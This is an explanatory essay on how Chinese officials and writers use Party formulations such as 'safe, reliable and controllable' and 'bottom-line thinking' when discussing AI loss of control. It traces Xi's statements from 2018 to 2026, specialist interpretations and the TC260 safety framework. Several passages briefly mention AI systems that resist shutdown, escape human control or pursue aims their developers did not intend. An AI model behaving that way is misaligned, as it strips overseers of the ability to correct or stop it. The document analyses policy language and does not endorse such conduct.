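# How Chinese writers use official phrases such as "safe, reliable and controllable" to discuss AI loss of control

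## What official formulations are and how quoting them might protect a writer

Chinese leaders speak about artificial intelligence (AI) largely in fixed phrases. They say AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and that officials who oversee it should practise "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Communist Party's term for preparing for the worst case and setting a limit that nobody may cross. Regulators, academics, journalists and bloggers repeat these phrases, and some add that AI could escape human control, which they call *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". Strictly, the term means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but Chinese authors also use it for ordinary malfunction or disorder.

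"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous. In Chinese policy it can mean that a technology does not depend on foreign suppliers, that attackers cannot break into it, that the Party supervises its political content, or that it obeys its human operators. Only the last meaning is the opposite of loss of control in the strict sense. But the Chinese words for "controllable" and "loss of control" share a character, and a writer can easily move from one to the other.

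China also censors what people publish. Platforms and propaganda offices remove texts, and authors can lose their accounts or jobs, or be detained. So it matters whether quoting Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, makes an essay on runaway AI safer to publish, and how freely its author can interpret the quotation.

### What counts as an official formulation

The Party's word for such a phrase is *tifa* (提法), which historians writing in English usually translate as "formulation". An official formulation states a political judgement and comes from the Party's leaders, who expect others to repeat it word for word. Many other Chinese political slogans look similar but lack this standing. Party media regularly print lists of new formulations but have not published a clear definition. In a RAND study, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Howard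 Wang (2025) therefore inferred four characteristics from how formulations are used, though he calls recognising one an art rather than a science.

A formulation expresses a judgement that depends on its exact wording. With the reforms of 2013, for example, Party leaders changed their description of the role of markets in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained why the new adjective was more accurate. Wang connects this concern for exact wording with the Party's belief that Marxism is a scientific method. On this view, if a phrase records a scientific finding, a paraphrase of it is wrong. Two authors argued in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, in 1978 that a minute difference in a formulation makes a massive difference in theory. In 2019 Chen Xi, then president of the Central Party School, still wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi*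 that nobody may alter important formulations at will.

The phrase must also get its authority from the leadership. For major policy, this means the Central Committee and the documents it issues collectively, such as plenum communiqués and Five-Year Plans. Lower bodies can coin formulations if leaders have delegated the task to them, though Wang advises caution with these until a higher authority endorses them. A phrase coined by the public does not qualify, even if it is catchy and patriotic, and leaders may take it as a challenge.

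Leaders then distribute the phrase through documents, newspapers and compulsory meetings, because it cannot direct anyone unless it reaches the Party's organs. At Politburo study sessions, members hear from an expert and from Xi. Party committees and grassroots branches hold their own meetings, which members must attend at least once a quarter. Wang warns against the way outsiders usually measure a phrase's importance, which is to count how often it appears in one document. Many analysts made much of the 91 occurrences of "security" in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous report. Repetition is informative only when it occurs across many outlets, because it then shows cadres (Party officials) responding.

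Wang's remaining characteristic comes from Marxist theory, which treats politics as a series of contradictions that the Party identifies and resolves. Many formulations describe such a contradiction or present it as resolved, often with the verb *tongchou* (统筹), which means to plan two things as a single whole. One that bears directly on AI is the "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The Chinese *anquan* (安全) covers both security and safety, so the "security" in this phrase is the same word as the "safe" in "safe, reliable and controllable". A writer who worries about AI can therefore cite a second top-level phrase, but is then obliged to support development too.

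### From closed debate to public repetition

The Party first develops its formulations out of public view. Wang describes its internal (*neibu*) system as a patchwork of restricted documents in which cadres may disagree with one another. For a major document, leaders appoint a drafting team and give it directions. The team researches and writes a draft, other leaders and offices send in revisions, and the Politburo or another body approves the result. Choosing a phrase can require a separate debate. A group that the Party set up in 1986 to plan political reform had already agreed on the motive, method and aim of its proposal, but spent two days debating what to call it before settling on "building a socialist democracy".

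Outside experts supply material too. Air force theorists wrote of a "world-class air force" some years before Xi called for a "world-class military" in 2016, and Wang thinks the later phrase very likely grew out of the earlier one. Likewise, an expert who publishes an article on AI risk may have already argued the point more bluntly in papers that outsiders cannot get.

Once the leaders agree on a phrase, they announce it in public (*gongkai*) channels, above all in the *People's Daily* and through the state news agency Xinhua. Editorials in the *People's Daily* rank highest, followed by articles signed "commentator", and both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. General articles rank below them. Wang uses "semi-authoritative" for articles in between, which influential officials write under their own names in lesser newspapers. His example is an article by Qu Qingshan, who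 directed the Central Committee's office for Party history and explained the timetable of Xi's "Chinese Dream" in the *Beijing Daily*, a paper under the city's Party committee. Readers had to take the article seriously but could not assume that it stated the Party's position.

In the last step, officials below the top leadership declare their stand (*biaotai*, 表态), which means showing loyalty by publicly repeating the phrase. An official who dislikes the phrase can leave it out, so silence can be read as disagreement. Officials can also promote a different phrase, but this has been very rare since the time of Jiang Zemin (general secretary from 1989 to 2002).

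The history of "integrated approach to development and security" shows the whole cycle, including how it can stall. In 2014 Xi tried out several phrases that gave security the same weight as economic growth, whereas an older formulation made development the top priority. Few followed him. The drafters of the Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and of the next Five-Year Plan kept development first. The leadership did not collectively adopt the new phrase until 2020, after which newspapers used it widely. Wang's search of a Chinese database found 40 references in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. He notes that an analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi was meeting resistance, because the earlier lack of repetition became visible only after others took up the phrase.

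Repeating an official phrase does not prove that a writer believes it. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, whom Wang cites, that a report to superiors is good only if it refers to the tasks they assigned, however much other work has been done. Xi has complained about cadres who memorise phrases and go no further. A quotation from Xi in an essay on AI is likewise poor evidence of what the writer thinks about AI, because the writer may have included it to avoid the oddness of leaving it out.

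### Who notices a change of wording

All this assumes that the audience pays attention to wording. Yin Yuan tested that assumption in a 2024 dissertation, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using automated string matching to extract 25,776 catchphrases from 2.5 million ideological texts written between 1921 and 2019. Yuan then compared five pairs of near-identical phrases using word embeddings, which infer a word's meaning from the words that appear near it. Small changes in wording did shift the phrases' positions on three scales: state to market, concentrated to collective power within the Party, and authoritarian to democratic values. A survey indicated that the political elite noticed these shifts while the general public did not, and training alone did not make the public equally sensitive to them.

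This implies that an ordinary reader of a blog post on AI will probably notice that the author has quoted Xi, but will probably miss that the author has dropped a word or swapped one adjective for another. Censors are harder to classify. A propaganda official who has sat through years of study meetings belongs roughly to Yuan's elite. A young moderator at an internet company may read more like the public, and a keyword filter only matches strings. A platform could therefore let through an altered phrase that annoys the propaganda department, or block one that the department would accept.

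Yuan's survey also examined changes within the catchphrases, so it doesn't cover the most common manoeuvre, which is to quote a phrase exactly and add new content after it. If a writer copies "safe, reliable and controllable" word for word and then adds a paragraph on machines that resist shutdown, a reader would have to judge the argument to notice any change.

### The case that quotation protects

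The best theoretical reason to expect quoting official phrases to protect a writer comes from *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), by the political scientists O'Brien and Li. They studied villagers who used the state's own laws, policies and slogans to fight local officials, which they called "rightful resistance". These villagers acted near the boundary of permitted channels, used the commitments of the powerful against those who ignored them, exploited divisions within the state and drew on support from the wider public.

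In one of the poorest villages of Sheqi county, in Henan province, a group of residents protested against thirty-seven fees that totalled far more than the central government's limit of 5 per cent of the village's net income per head. They handed county officials a copy of the State Council regulations, which the prefecture, one level up, had distributed. They were implicitly threatening to go to the prefecture next and ask it to enforce the rules.

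An official who dismisses a claim made in the regime's own vocabulary risks being accused of hypocrisy or disloyalty. The vocabulary also helps the complainants find sympathisers higher up. O'Brien and Li write that arguing this way "may afford a measure of protection" when plans go wrong.

Much of this also applies to writers on AI. O'Brien and Li's definition of "central policy" covers nearly every authoritative pronouncement, from statutes to leaders' speeches and prominent newspaper editorials, so a remark by Xi about controllable AI would qualify. Writers can also use the method to make new demands. O'Brien (2013), in *Rightful resistance revisited*, describes a message on a storefront in Hebei province: "We're citizens. Return us our citizenship rights." Its author had never enjoyed those rights, but asked for them as if somebody had taken them away. An essayist who argues that the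 word "controllable" already obliges companies to build AI that people can switch off would similarly be presenting a new demand as an existing commitment.

Other parts of the theory do not apply well. The villagers could point to a 5 per cent limit and an official who had exceeded it. "Controllable" sets no numerical limit, and the essayist usually accuses nobody. That makes the essay less provocative, but it also leaves no local wrongdoer for a higher official to overrule, and O'Brien regards elite allies as a key reason why rightful resistance is safer than protest that edges towards rebellion. He describes complainants who were thrilled when an official wrote on their petition that it was legal to disseminate central policies. Evidently they had wanted somebody with rank to confirm that they were allowed to quote the policy.

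A person who is right about central policy may not be safe, even with a senior official's support. In 2005 villagers in Linyi, in Shandong province, sued local authorities who had demanded sterilisations. A senior official of the national family planning commission applauded the villagers and called the practices they described "definitely illegal". Linyi authorities nevertheless seized the villagers' self-trained lawyer in Beijing and took him back to Linyi. O'Brien and Li mention the case in a footnote to their chapter.

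### The case that quotation binds

The same habit of verbatim repetition can also support the opposite conclusion. According to Wang, the Party insists on exact wording to ensure that the approved idea arrives intact. Internal newsletters have circulated lists of new formulations with their meanings, and lower-level Party secretaries are responsible for supplying the correct interpretation. Someone who quotes an official phrase is therefore using words whose meaning others have already decided.

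Party authorities sometimes enforce official wording. In 2019 the *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, printed a student's question about why it was wrong to say that the Party had "transformed from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Zhang Zhiming, who directed the school's department of Party building, replied that the Central Committee did not use this phrase, that the correct one was much longer, and that nobody should shorten it. Two former general secretaries, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had used the short form, but Zhang claimed that cadres who now did so were violating Party discipline. In 1953 the Central Committee wrote to every Party committee, ministry and newspaper to withdraw the slogan "technology leans to one side" and told them to speak instead of learning from the Soviet Union's advanced science and technology.

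If writers on AI are in the same position, quoting Xi could make things worse for them. When an essay begins with his words, the censor has a reason to compare its argument with the official reading and may decide that it misrepresents him. Writers avoid that risk if they never mention him.

This objection is serious, but the evidence for it is limited. Zhang and the Central Committee objected to wrong wording, and Zhang was addressing Party members. A writer who quotes the phrase exactly does not make that error, and one outside the Party is not subject to its internal discipline, though other rules apply. Wang describes corrections in the Party's media as infrequent. Official language also constrains leaders. In a 2012 essay for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, Qian Gang observed that the Party is in a sense "held hostage" by its own vocabularies.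 Leaders who keep calling for controllable AI would find it awkward to punish someone for asking whether AI is controllable.

How strictly writers must follow an official phrase probably depends on the type of phrase. *The Rule of Discourse* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) examines state media posts on the platform Weibo from November 2021 to November 2022, under China's zero-COVID policy, and distinguishes four types of official discourse: ideological, imperative, directive and communicative. Imperative language secured compliance by local governments, while directive language left them room to adapt. In the paper's models, discourse accounted for nearly as much of the variation in the strictness of the policy as all socio-economic factors combined. These findings concern local governments, so they apply to essayists only by analogy. But "safe, reliable and controllable" names a goal without specifying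 how to reach it, whereas the sentence that Zhang defended states what the Party is, so writers can probably interpret the goal more freely.

### Permission, protection and room for interpretation

Part of the disagreement arises because "quoting Xi works" can mean quite different things. One possible meaning concerns **topic permission**, which is whether people may raise a subject in public at all. Qian sorts political vocabulary by colour: deep red for Mao-era relics such as "class struggle", light red for terms the Party officially sanctions today, light blue for terms the media may use though top leaders rarely do, and deep blue for forbidden terms such as "separation of powers". If leaders have spoken of a danger, others can usually mention it, with or without a quotation.

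**Author protection** is the narrower question of whether quoting a formulation makes deletion or punishment less likely than it would be for the same text without the quotation. **Room for interpretation** is how far a writer can move the phrase from its usual meaning before somebody corrects or censors it.

The cases already described show that a subject can be open to discussion without the speaker being protected or having much room for interpretation. In Linyi the subject was open enough for a national official to discuss it with approval, but the lawyer still had no protection. The student at the Party School could ask about the Party's transformation and received an answer in print, but there was almost no room for interpretation. In the countryside generally, O'Brien and Li found that villagers could contest how officials enforced birth control, including favouritism in handing out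 quotas and the destruction of homes, but could not make such claims against the policy itself. Someone writing about AI could face a similar boundary, with plenty of freedom to discuss how developers should control their systems but much less to ask whether the country should be building them.

Five questions, put to each text in turn, keep these matters separate:

1. Who wrote it, and where did it appear? A *People's Daily* commentator, a professor in a university journal and an anonymous blogger may print the same six characters with very different authority behind them.
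2. Where in the text does the formulation stand? An opening salute that the author never returns to is probably a declaration of loyalty. A phrase that serves as a premise, so that the argument would collapse without it, is a bid to interpret.
3. Which risk does the author attach to it? "Controllable" may introduce a warning about foreign chips, hackers, fake news or unemployment, and only sometimes one about systems that people can no longer stop.
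4. What demand follows? A call for more research costs the reader nothing. A call for licences, compulsory testing or a halt in development touches companies and ministries.
5. What happened to the text afterwards? It may still be online, or an official outlet may have reprinted it, an editor may have altered it, or a platform may have removed it.

### Why surviving texts cannot prove protection

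What happens to a text is the hardest question to answer, because deleted texts tend to disappear from the record. Suppose that 1,000 people write essays on AI loss of control, that 900 of them quote Xi, and that censors delete one essay in ten regardless of whether it quotes him. That leaves 810 essays with a quotation and 90 without. A researcher who collects the surviving essays finds that nine in ten quote Xi and may well conclude that the quotation protected them, even though quoting had no effect in this example. To measure protection, the researcher must compare the survival rate of essays that quote Xi with that of essays that don't, and needs the deleted texts to calculate either rate.

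Studies of rightful resistance have a related weakness, which O'Brien concedes. He writes that he and Li "select on the dependent variable unabashedly", meaning that they chose episodes because rightful resistance had occurred in them. They say little about how common it is compared with other kinds of protest, and they stopped following people who gave up or moved on to other methods, including violence. Their book shows convincingly that the tactic exists and how it works, but readers can't use it to estimate how often people try the tactic or stick with it.

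Rank and editorial review also make it harder to tell whether quoting protects a writer. A professor at the Central Party School is more likely than a blogger to quote Xi and less likely to have an article deleted, and the professor's position may explain both. At Chinese universities, Wang reports, propaganda staff check a publication for inaccurate terms after its ordinary editors have finished. An article that has passed such a review already has institutional approval, and an editor may have added the quotation. Quoting could also seem less protective than it is. If people who write the riskiest essays quote the most because they have the most to fear, essays that quote could be deleted more often than others even though the phrase helps each of them a little.

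If an essay that quotes an official phrase is deleted, this shows that quoting doesn't guarantee protection, though the risk of deletion might have been even higher without the phrase. Researchers could get better evidence by posting pairs of texts that differ only in the quotation. Without such an experiment, they could look for an author who wrote about the same subject both with and without the phrase, or for a reprint that kept the phrase but dropped the warning about AI.

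## What leaders have said about controllable AI, 2018 to 2026

Readers need to know what the leaders said to judge how far an essayist has stretched a phrase. The public record on controllable AI is fairly short, and five statements matter most. Three come from Politburo study sessions, after which the public usually sees only a Xinhua summary.

| Date | Occasion | Chinese wording | English wording |
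|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Study session on AI | 安全、可靠、可控 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| | | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always remains under human control" |
| 25 April 2025 | Study session on AI | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| | | 自主可控 | "independent, controllable" |
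| 30 January 2026 | Study session on future industries | 技术失控 | loss of control of technology |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| | | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" |
| | | 防范失控的措施 | "measures to forestall loss of control" |

Outside translators supplied the English for 2018, and the English for January 2026 is a literal rendering. The rest is official.

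### An older promise of human control

At its first study session on AI, in October 2018, the Politburo heard a lecture by Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, translated Xinhua's summary of what followed (*Translation*, 2018). Xi spoke mostly about growth, talent and the core technologies that he wanted China to hold firmly in its own hands. He recommended wider use of AI in public security and environmental protection and then, in his only sentence on risk, said officials should analyse and prevent potential dangers, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He did not say who should control AI or what might happen if nobody could.

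Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for partners in China's overseas investment programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text in Chinese as *全球人工智能治理倡议* and in English as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The *Initiative* turns the 2018 adjectives "safe, reliable and controllable" into nouns and adds fairness. It also asks "R&D entities" to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This request appears in a list of engineering goals that includes explainability, predictability, accurate data, and technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The text does not describe what a failure to keep AI under human control would look like.

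When Xi called for human control of AI in Shanghai in 2026, he used the same ten Chinese characters as a demand made nearly three years earlier. He also added the word *shikong* ("loss of control").

In between came the second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi went back to the three adjectives of 2018, but had more to say about risk. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) has him describing the risks as "unprecedented" and calling for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used this set of systems again in both of his 2026 statements, each time for a different purpose:

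- In April 2025 monitoring, warning and response were to make AI safe, reliable and controllable.
- In January 2026 the same systems were to deal in advance with loss of control of technology, breaches of ethics and misuse of data.
- In July 2026, with laws and regulations added to the list, they were to secure a safety floor, prevent misuse and keep AI always under human control.

This is about the best evidence in Xi's own words for reading "controllable" as "obedient to people", but it is circumstantial. Xi does not define the word in any of these texts, and he could give the same systems several jobs without meaning that the jobs are identical.

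### What the January summary left out

The session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", and AI was not its main focus. Xi listed these industries as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave the lecture.

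Xinhua published its summary the next day. In that version, which the Washington think tank CSIS (2026) reprinted with a translation, Xi only asked officials to "guard against related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* published the full speech four months later, on 1 June (CGTN 2026), under the title *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"). In it, Xi (2026) named the risks: 技术失控 (technology out of control), 伦理失范 (ethical misconduct) and 数据滥用 (misuse of data).

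So anyone who had inferred in February that Xi had not mentioned loss of control would have been wrong. The same caution applies to April 2025, when specialists again had only a summary and could not tell whether Xi had mentioned dangers that Xinhua's editors left out.

"Technology" in the January sentence covers everything from fusion reactors to brain implants, so the wording doesn't show that Xi was warning about AI in particular. He wanted regulation that keeps industry lively (放得活) while managing it well (管得好), and most of the speech is about how to build these industries faster and with less waste.

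### The Shanghai speech

Xi's address to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is different because its full text was public from the start, in Chinese and in official English. In Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, the language of control appears in three places and serves a different purpose in each.

The second of Xi's four proposals to all countries was on risk. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take both "inherent and secondary" risks seriously, prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He ended the proposal by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. He did not name the United States, though it is the obvious target. A Chinese author who quotes the proposal at length therefore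 repeats a complaint about American policy as well as the warning about risk.

Later in the speech, he used the familiar "安全、可靠、可控" to describe what China itself was doing, in a sentence that closely follows the April 2025 summary but changes one verb. In 2025 officials were to "accelerate the formulation and improvement" of laws and ethical rules, and in 2026 China was "continuously improving" them. The official translators rendered the three adjectives as "safe, secure and controllable", dropping "reliable" although the Chinese was the same. Xi added that the fine steed of AI should gallop with speed and stability.

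*Shikong* (loss of control) comes near the end. In the Chinese sentence, the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The official English has only "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", which weakens the link between speed and precautions. On the Chinese wording, precautions should keep up with capability. This is more useful to an author who wants stricter testing than to one who wants a halt, because Xi took rapid progress for granted and did not propose slowing it.

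He also did not say who might lose control of what. Given the setting, AI systems are the natural reading, but 失控 has no grammatical object in the sentence, so an author could quote it unchanged when writing about a rogue agent or a flood of fake videos.

### Four uses of one word

Official texts contain an example of each meaning of "controllable", though in two cases officials expressed the idea without using the word directly.

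The clearest example of "controllable" meaning free from foreign dependence comes from the April 2025 session. Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and foundational software, and for an AI hardware and software base that is 自主可控. Xinhua translated this as "independent, controllable". *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "autonomously controllable", which an English reader might take to mean machines that control themselves. Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, explained that 自主可控 means freedom from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference".

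Three paragraphs later in the same Xinhua summary, Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Both passages use the characters 可控 ("controllable"), but a model trained entirely on Chinese chips could meet the demand for independence even if its operators couldn't control it, and a fully controllable model on American chips would not meet that demand. Officials sometimes combine the wordings. In a June 2024 speech to scientists, Xi called for important supply chains to be 自主安全可控 ("independent, secure and controllable").

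Xi was explicit about political supervision in a speech on culture to the Politburo on 28 October 2024. He said that the Party could not pass the test of long-term rule without passing the test of the internet, and that it must therefore manage propaganda, ideology, the media and the internet. He added that officials facing new technologies such as generative AI should coordinate development and security. He used the verb 管 (manage), not 可控 (controllable). But the passage shows that a propaganda official who hears that AI must be controllable is likely to take this to mean that somebody is responsible for what a chatbot tells people about politics.

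Security against attackers is harder to isolate. The closest example is probably the October 2023 Initiative, which lists controllability among its general aims and then opposes the "theft, tampering, leaking" of personal information and the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. In July 2026 Xi likewise placed "abuses and malicious use" under the heading "secure and controllable" (安全可控). In both cases the danger comes from people who use or break into a system.

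Xi's July 2026 speech is the best example of a leader discussing AI's obedience to human operators, because he spoke directly of human control and called AI a tool.

Specialists can interpret "controllable" differently even when reading the same text. In the 2025 forum, the writer Kevin Neville grouped "controllability" with "self-reliance", as a response to American restrictions on chips. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, treated "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a statement about risk. Both interpretations are right for the specific passages they were based on.

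### Where the bottom line comes in

"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) has a longer history outside AI policy. Xi featured it prominently in a January 2019 speech on major risks, and the Party's National Security Commission returned to it at a meeting in May 2023. It is a general doctrine, so applying it to AI is not obviously a misuse, but the term does not appear in any of the five published statements in the table.

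The absence of "bottom-line thinking" from the April 2025 text is especially striking because the Politburo used the term at a meeting on the economy the same day. The leaders said there that external shocks were growing and that officials should strengthen bottom-line thinking and prepare ample contingency plans. In Xinhua's summary of the AI session, which has a whole paragraph on unprecedented risks, Xi asks for monitoring and emergency response without using the phrase that normally accompanies such advice.

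A little later in the economic text, the leaders used 底线 more concretely, telling officials to hold the 底线 of the "three guarantees", the basic spending that local governments must keep up. Here the word means a floor below which spending must not fall.

In Shanghai in 2026, Xi asked countries to 筑牢安全底线, literally to build a solid safety bottom line, meaning a minimum standard. The official English translation, "strengthen the line of security", drops the wording that links the phrase to the Party's doctrine. Xi did not say where the bottom line lies or what would count as falling below it.

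An essayist who writes that Xi has demanded bottom-line thinking about runaway AI is thus combining a doctrine about risk in general with a 2026 remark about a safety floor. The inference is reasonable. The doctrine requires officials to prepare for the worst case, so even a specialist in Party language could find it hard to say what is wrong with naming runaway AI as one.

### How specialists read the change

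DigiChina asked specialists to comment on the April 2025 session within days, and they drew different conclusions from the same Xinhua summary. Helen Toner of Georgetown was struck by how little had changed since 2018, despite enormous changes in the technology. Xi had not mentioned large language models, agents, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The choice of lecturer also suggested continuity, because Zheng Nanning is known for computer vision and pattern recognition, older fields than the ones then booming. Toner acknowledged that this was only a glimpse and that Chinese regulators plainly knew about generative AI.

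In DigiChina's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the speech as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. He cited the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the concrete monitoring and emergency measures, which he expected to lead to regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou also noted that Chinese leaders had not previously called AI risks unprecedented, and that a full paragraph on safety is unusual in such a document. They were more cautious about what it meant. Xi had named no technology or scenario, so the risks could have been anything from biased algorithms to existential threats. On their reading, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

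Toner and Singer are both right. Toner looked for new subjects and found none, while Singer found that the language had become stronger. Singer's evidence is a little weaker in Chinese, where "unprecedented risks" (前所未遇) is the second half of a couplet that begins with "unprecedented opportunities" (前所未有), so some of its force may come from the symmetry. The 2023 Initiative had already called AI risks "unpredictable", which is arguably closer to a worry about control than "unprecedented" is.

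The *Qiushi* text of June 2026 shows that Xinhua's editors can reduce a named list of dangers to "related risks". Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed frontier risks in 2025, and this now looks a bit more plausible. Toner's inference from what was missing looks weaker, at least as a guide to what the leaders said in private.

After the Shanghai speech, the debate shifted from how strong the language was to what it meant. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she warned that "control" has no single meaning in Chinese policy. She was not convinced that China's leaders share international safety researchers' concern about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.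 She thought the best hint that they might was the distinction between "inherent" risks, which could include flaws in a model's design, and "secondary" ones. An essay published a day earlier in the Party's theoretical journal pointed towards something broader, preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, put more emphasis on where Xi placed safety in his speech. Leaders used to mention it near the end or in a dutiful catch-all sentence, but Xi discussed it prominently in Shanghai and had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days before. Lu called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and argued that decision-makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, in Lu's view, China can claim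 to lead global governance only if it engages with fears that people elsewhere share.

The texts support Lu on where risk is placed. It comes in the second-to-last paragraph of the April 2025 summary and in the last of five points in the January 2026 speech, but in the second of four proposals in the Shanghai speech. However, the audience also changed. Both statements that contain "under human control" were meant for foreigners, one for the Belt and Road Forum and the other for an international conference. The published wording from Xi's Politburo study sessions was "controllable". Even within the Shanghai speech, human control appears in the advice for all countries, while "safe, reliable and controllable" describes China. Part of the apparent change over time may be a difference between diplomatic and domestic language.

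The January speech is the main evidence against that reading, since Xi was speaking to the Politburo and used *shikong* about technology in general. If he or another leader uses the word about AI at a study session or in a Party document, the case for a real change at home will be much stronger. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic and noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, but thought open-source development would continue for now.

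### From the Politburo to the classroom

Wang treats repetition by others as a test of a formulation's standing, and by that test the wordings in the table differ widely. Officials have been repeating "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, partly because of study lists, the reading assignments that propaganda departments send to Party branches, schools and offices.

Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025) is a guide to theoretical study in May for all staff and students. The university's propaganda department issued it on 30 April, five days after the Politburo session. Eleven of its twelve required items are Xi's speeches or reports of his activities, and the AI session is the third item. The guide reprints Xinhua's summary of that session in full, including the phrases 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") and 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). It also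 covers the economic meeting, including its reference to bottom-line thinking, and the culture speech in which Xi insisted that the Party manage the internet. The guide contains most of the vocabulary of control but doesn't explain how the terms relate to one another.

The optional readings include some explanation. The first is an article on seizing the historic opportunity of AI by Gao Wen, who briefed the leaders in 2018. Here he interprets Xi's statements on AI, which the subtitle speaks of deeply understanding. Another is "人是目的" ("Human beings are the end"), a philosophical essay on generative AI by An Weifu. Its inclusion is at least some evidence that a propaganda department will place philosophical reflection on AI beside the official text.

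The summary also reached institutions with little role in AI policy. Zhejiang's provincial transport department (浙江省交通运输厅) posted it, and a rail transport college in Hebei (河北轨道运输职业技术学院) printed it in a bulletin in May 2025.

Xi's January 2026 speech was first published as a Xinhua summary, which referred only to "related risks". Guangxi Medical University (2026) put this summary on its study list in February. The full text appeared in *Qiushi* in June, and universities began to circulate it, including Xi's passage on 技术失控. At Jishou University in Hunan, the Party committee took the article as the first item of its meeting on 12 June, according to the university's *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026). That booklet is marked as internal material, although the article was on public sale. An academic writing about loss of control in March had no published warning from this session to quote, but by mid-June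 could cite one from university study materials.

Between Xi's announcement of the 2023 Initiative and his Shanghai speech, officials kept promoting it and its promise of human control. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that Gao Lin, then head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, made three proposals in November 2023. He suggested using the Initiative to guide technical standards, making it part of international exchanges and organising discussions of it at major events. He was speaking at a meeting of the standards committee that published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework the following year. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) records that China submitted the Initiative again in November 2025, to a United Nations panel on science and technology.

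Conference speakers also repeat the phrases. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai meeting, wrote for DigiChina's forum that officials and academics used careful language on stage, which companies would then interpret and might benefit from following. At the earlier World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, in November 2025, Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told a session on internet law that AI must develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner". China Daily's report shows that he took much else from the April summary. He called AI a strategic technology driving a new round of scientific and industrial transformation, and promised to "grasp the trends and patterns of AI development", which is almost identical to Xinhua's English wording.

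Li wanted the state to set precise legal "red lines and high lines" for AI, meaning prohibitions and higher standards to aim for. Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the internet regulator, named the dangers that Xi had not specified in April. His examples of new technical risks were gaps in data security, algorithmic bias and deepfakes. He asked for better standards, ethics guidelines and stronger enforcement against illegal uses. In China Daily's account, neither man mentioned an AI system that its operators could no longer stop.

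## How regulators and their experts spelled out loss of control

Two months before the two officials spoke in Wuzhen, a committee under Yang Jianwen's agency published a description of the danger that neither of them mentioned. The description appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and precautions published every September since 2024. The committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), drafts technical standards and produces the Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

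Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI in the Chinese literature. It therefore started from the everyday word and identified two senses. In the first, a person or machine stops following set rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that swerves off the pavement is out of control in the first sense even if its owner can switch it off. Only the second sense is loss of control in the strict meaning, but the Framework contains both.

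### What the drafters changed in 2025

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) uses "loss of control" in the first sense in a passage on finance, energy, telecommunications and self-driving cars. The passage lists it alongside poor performance and service interruptions, and attributes it to improper use and outside attacks. The framework uses the second sense only in the last risk in its catalogue, under the heading of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future.

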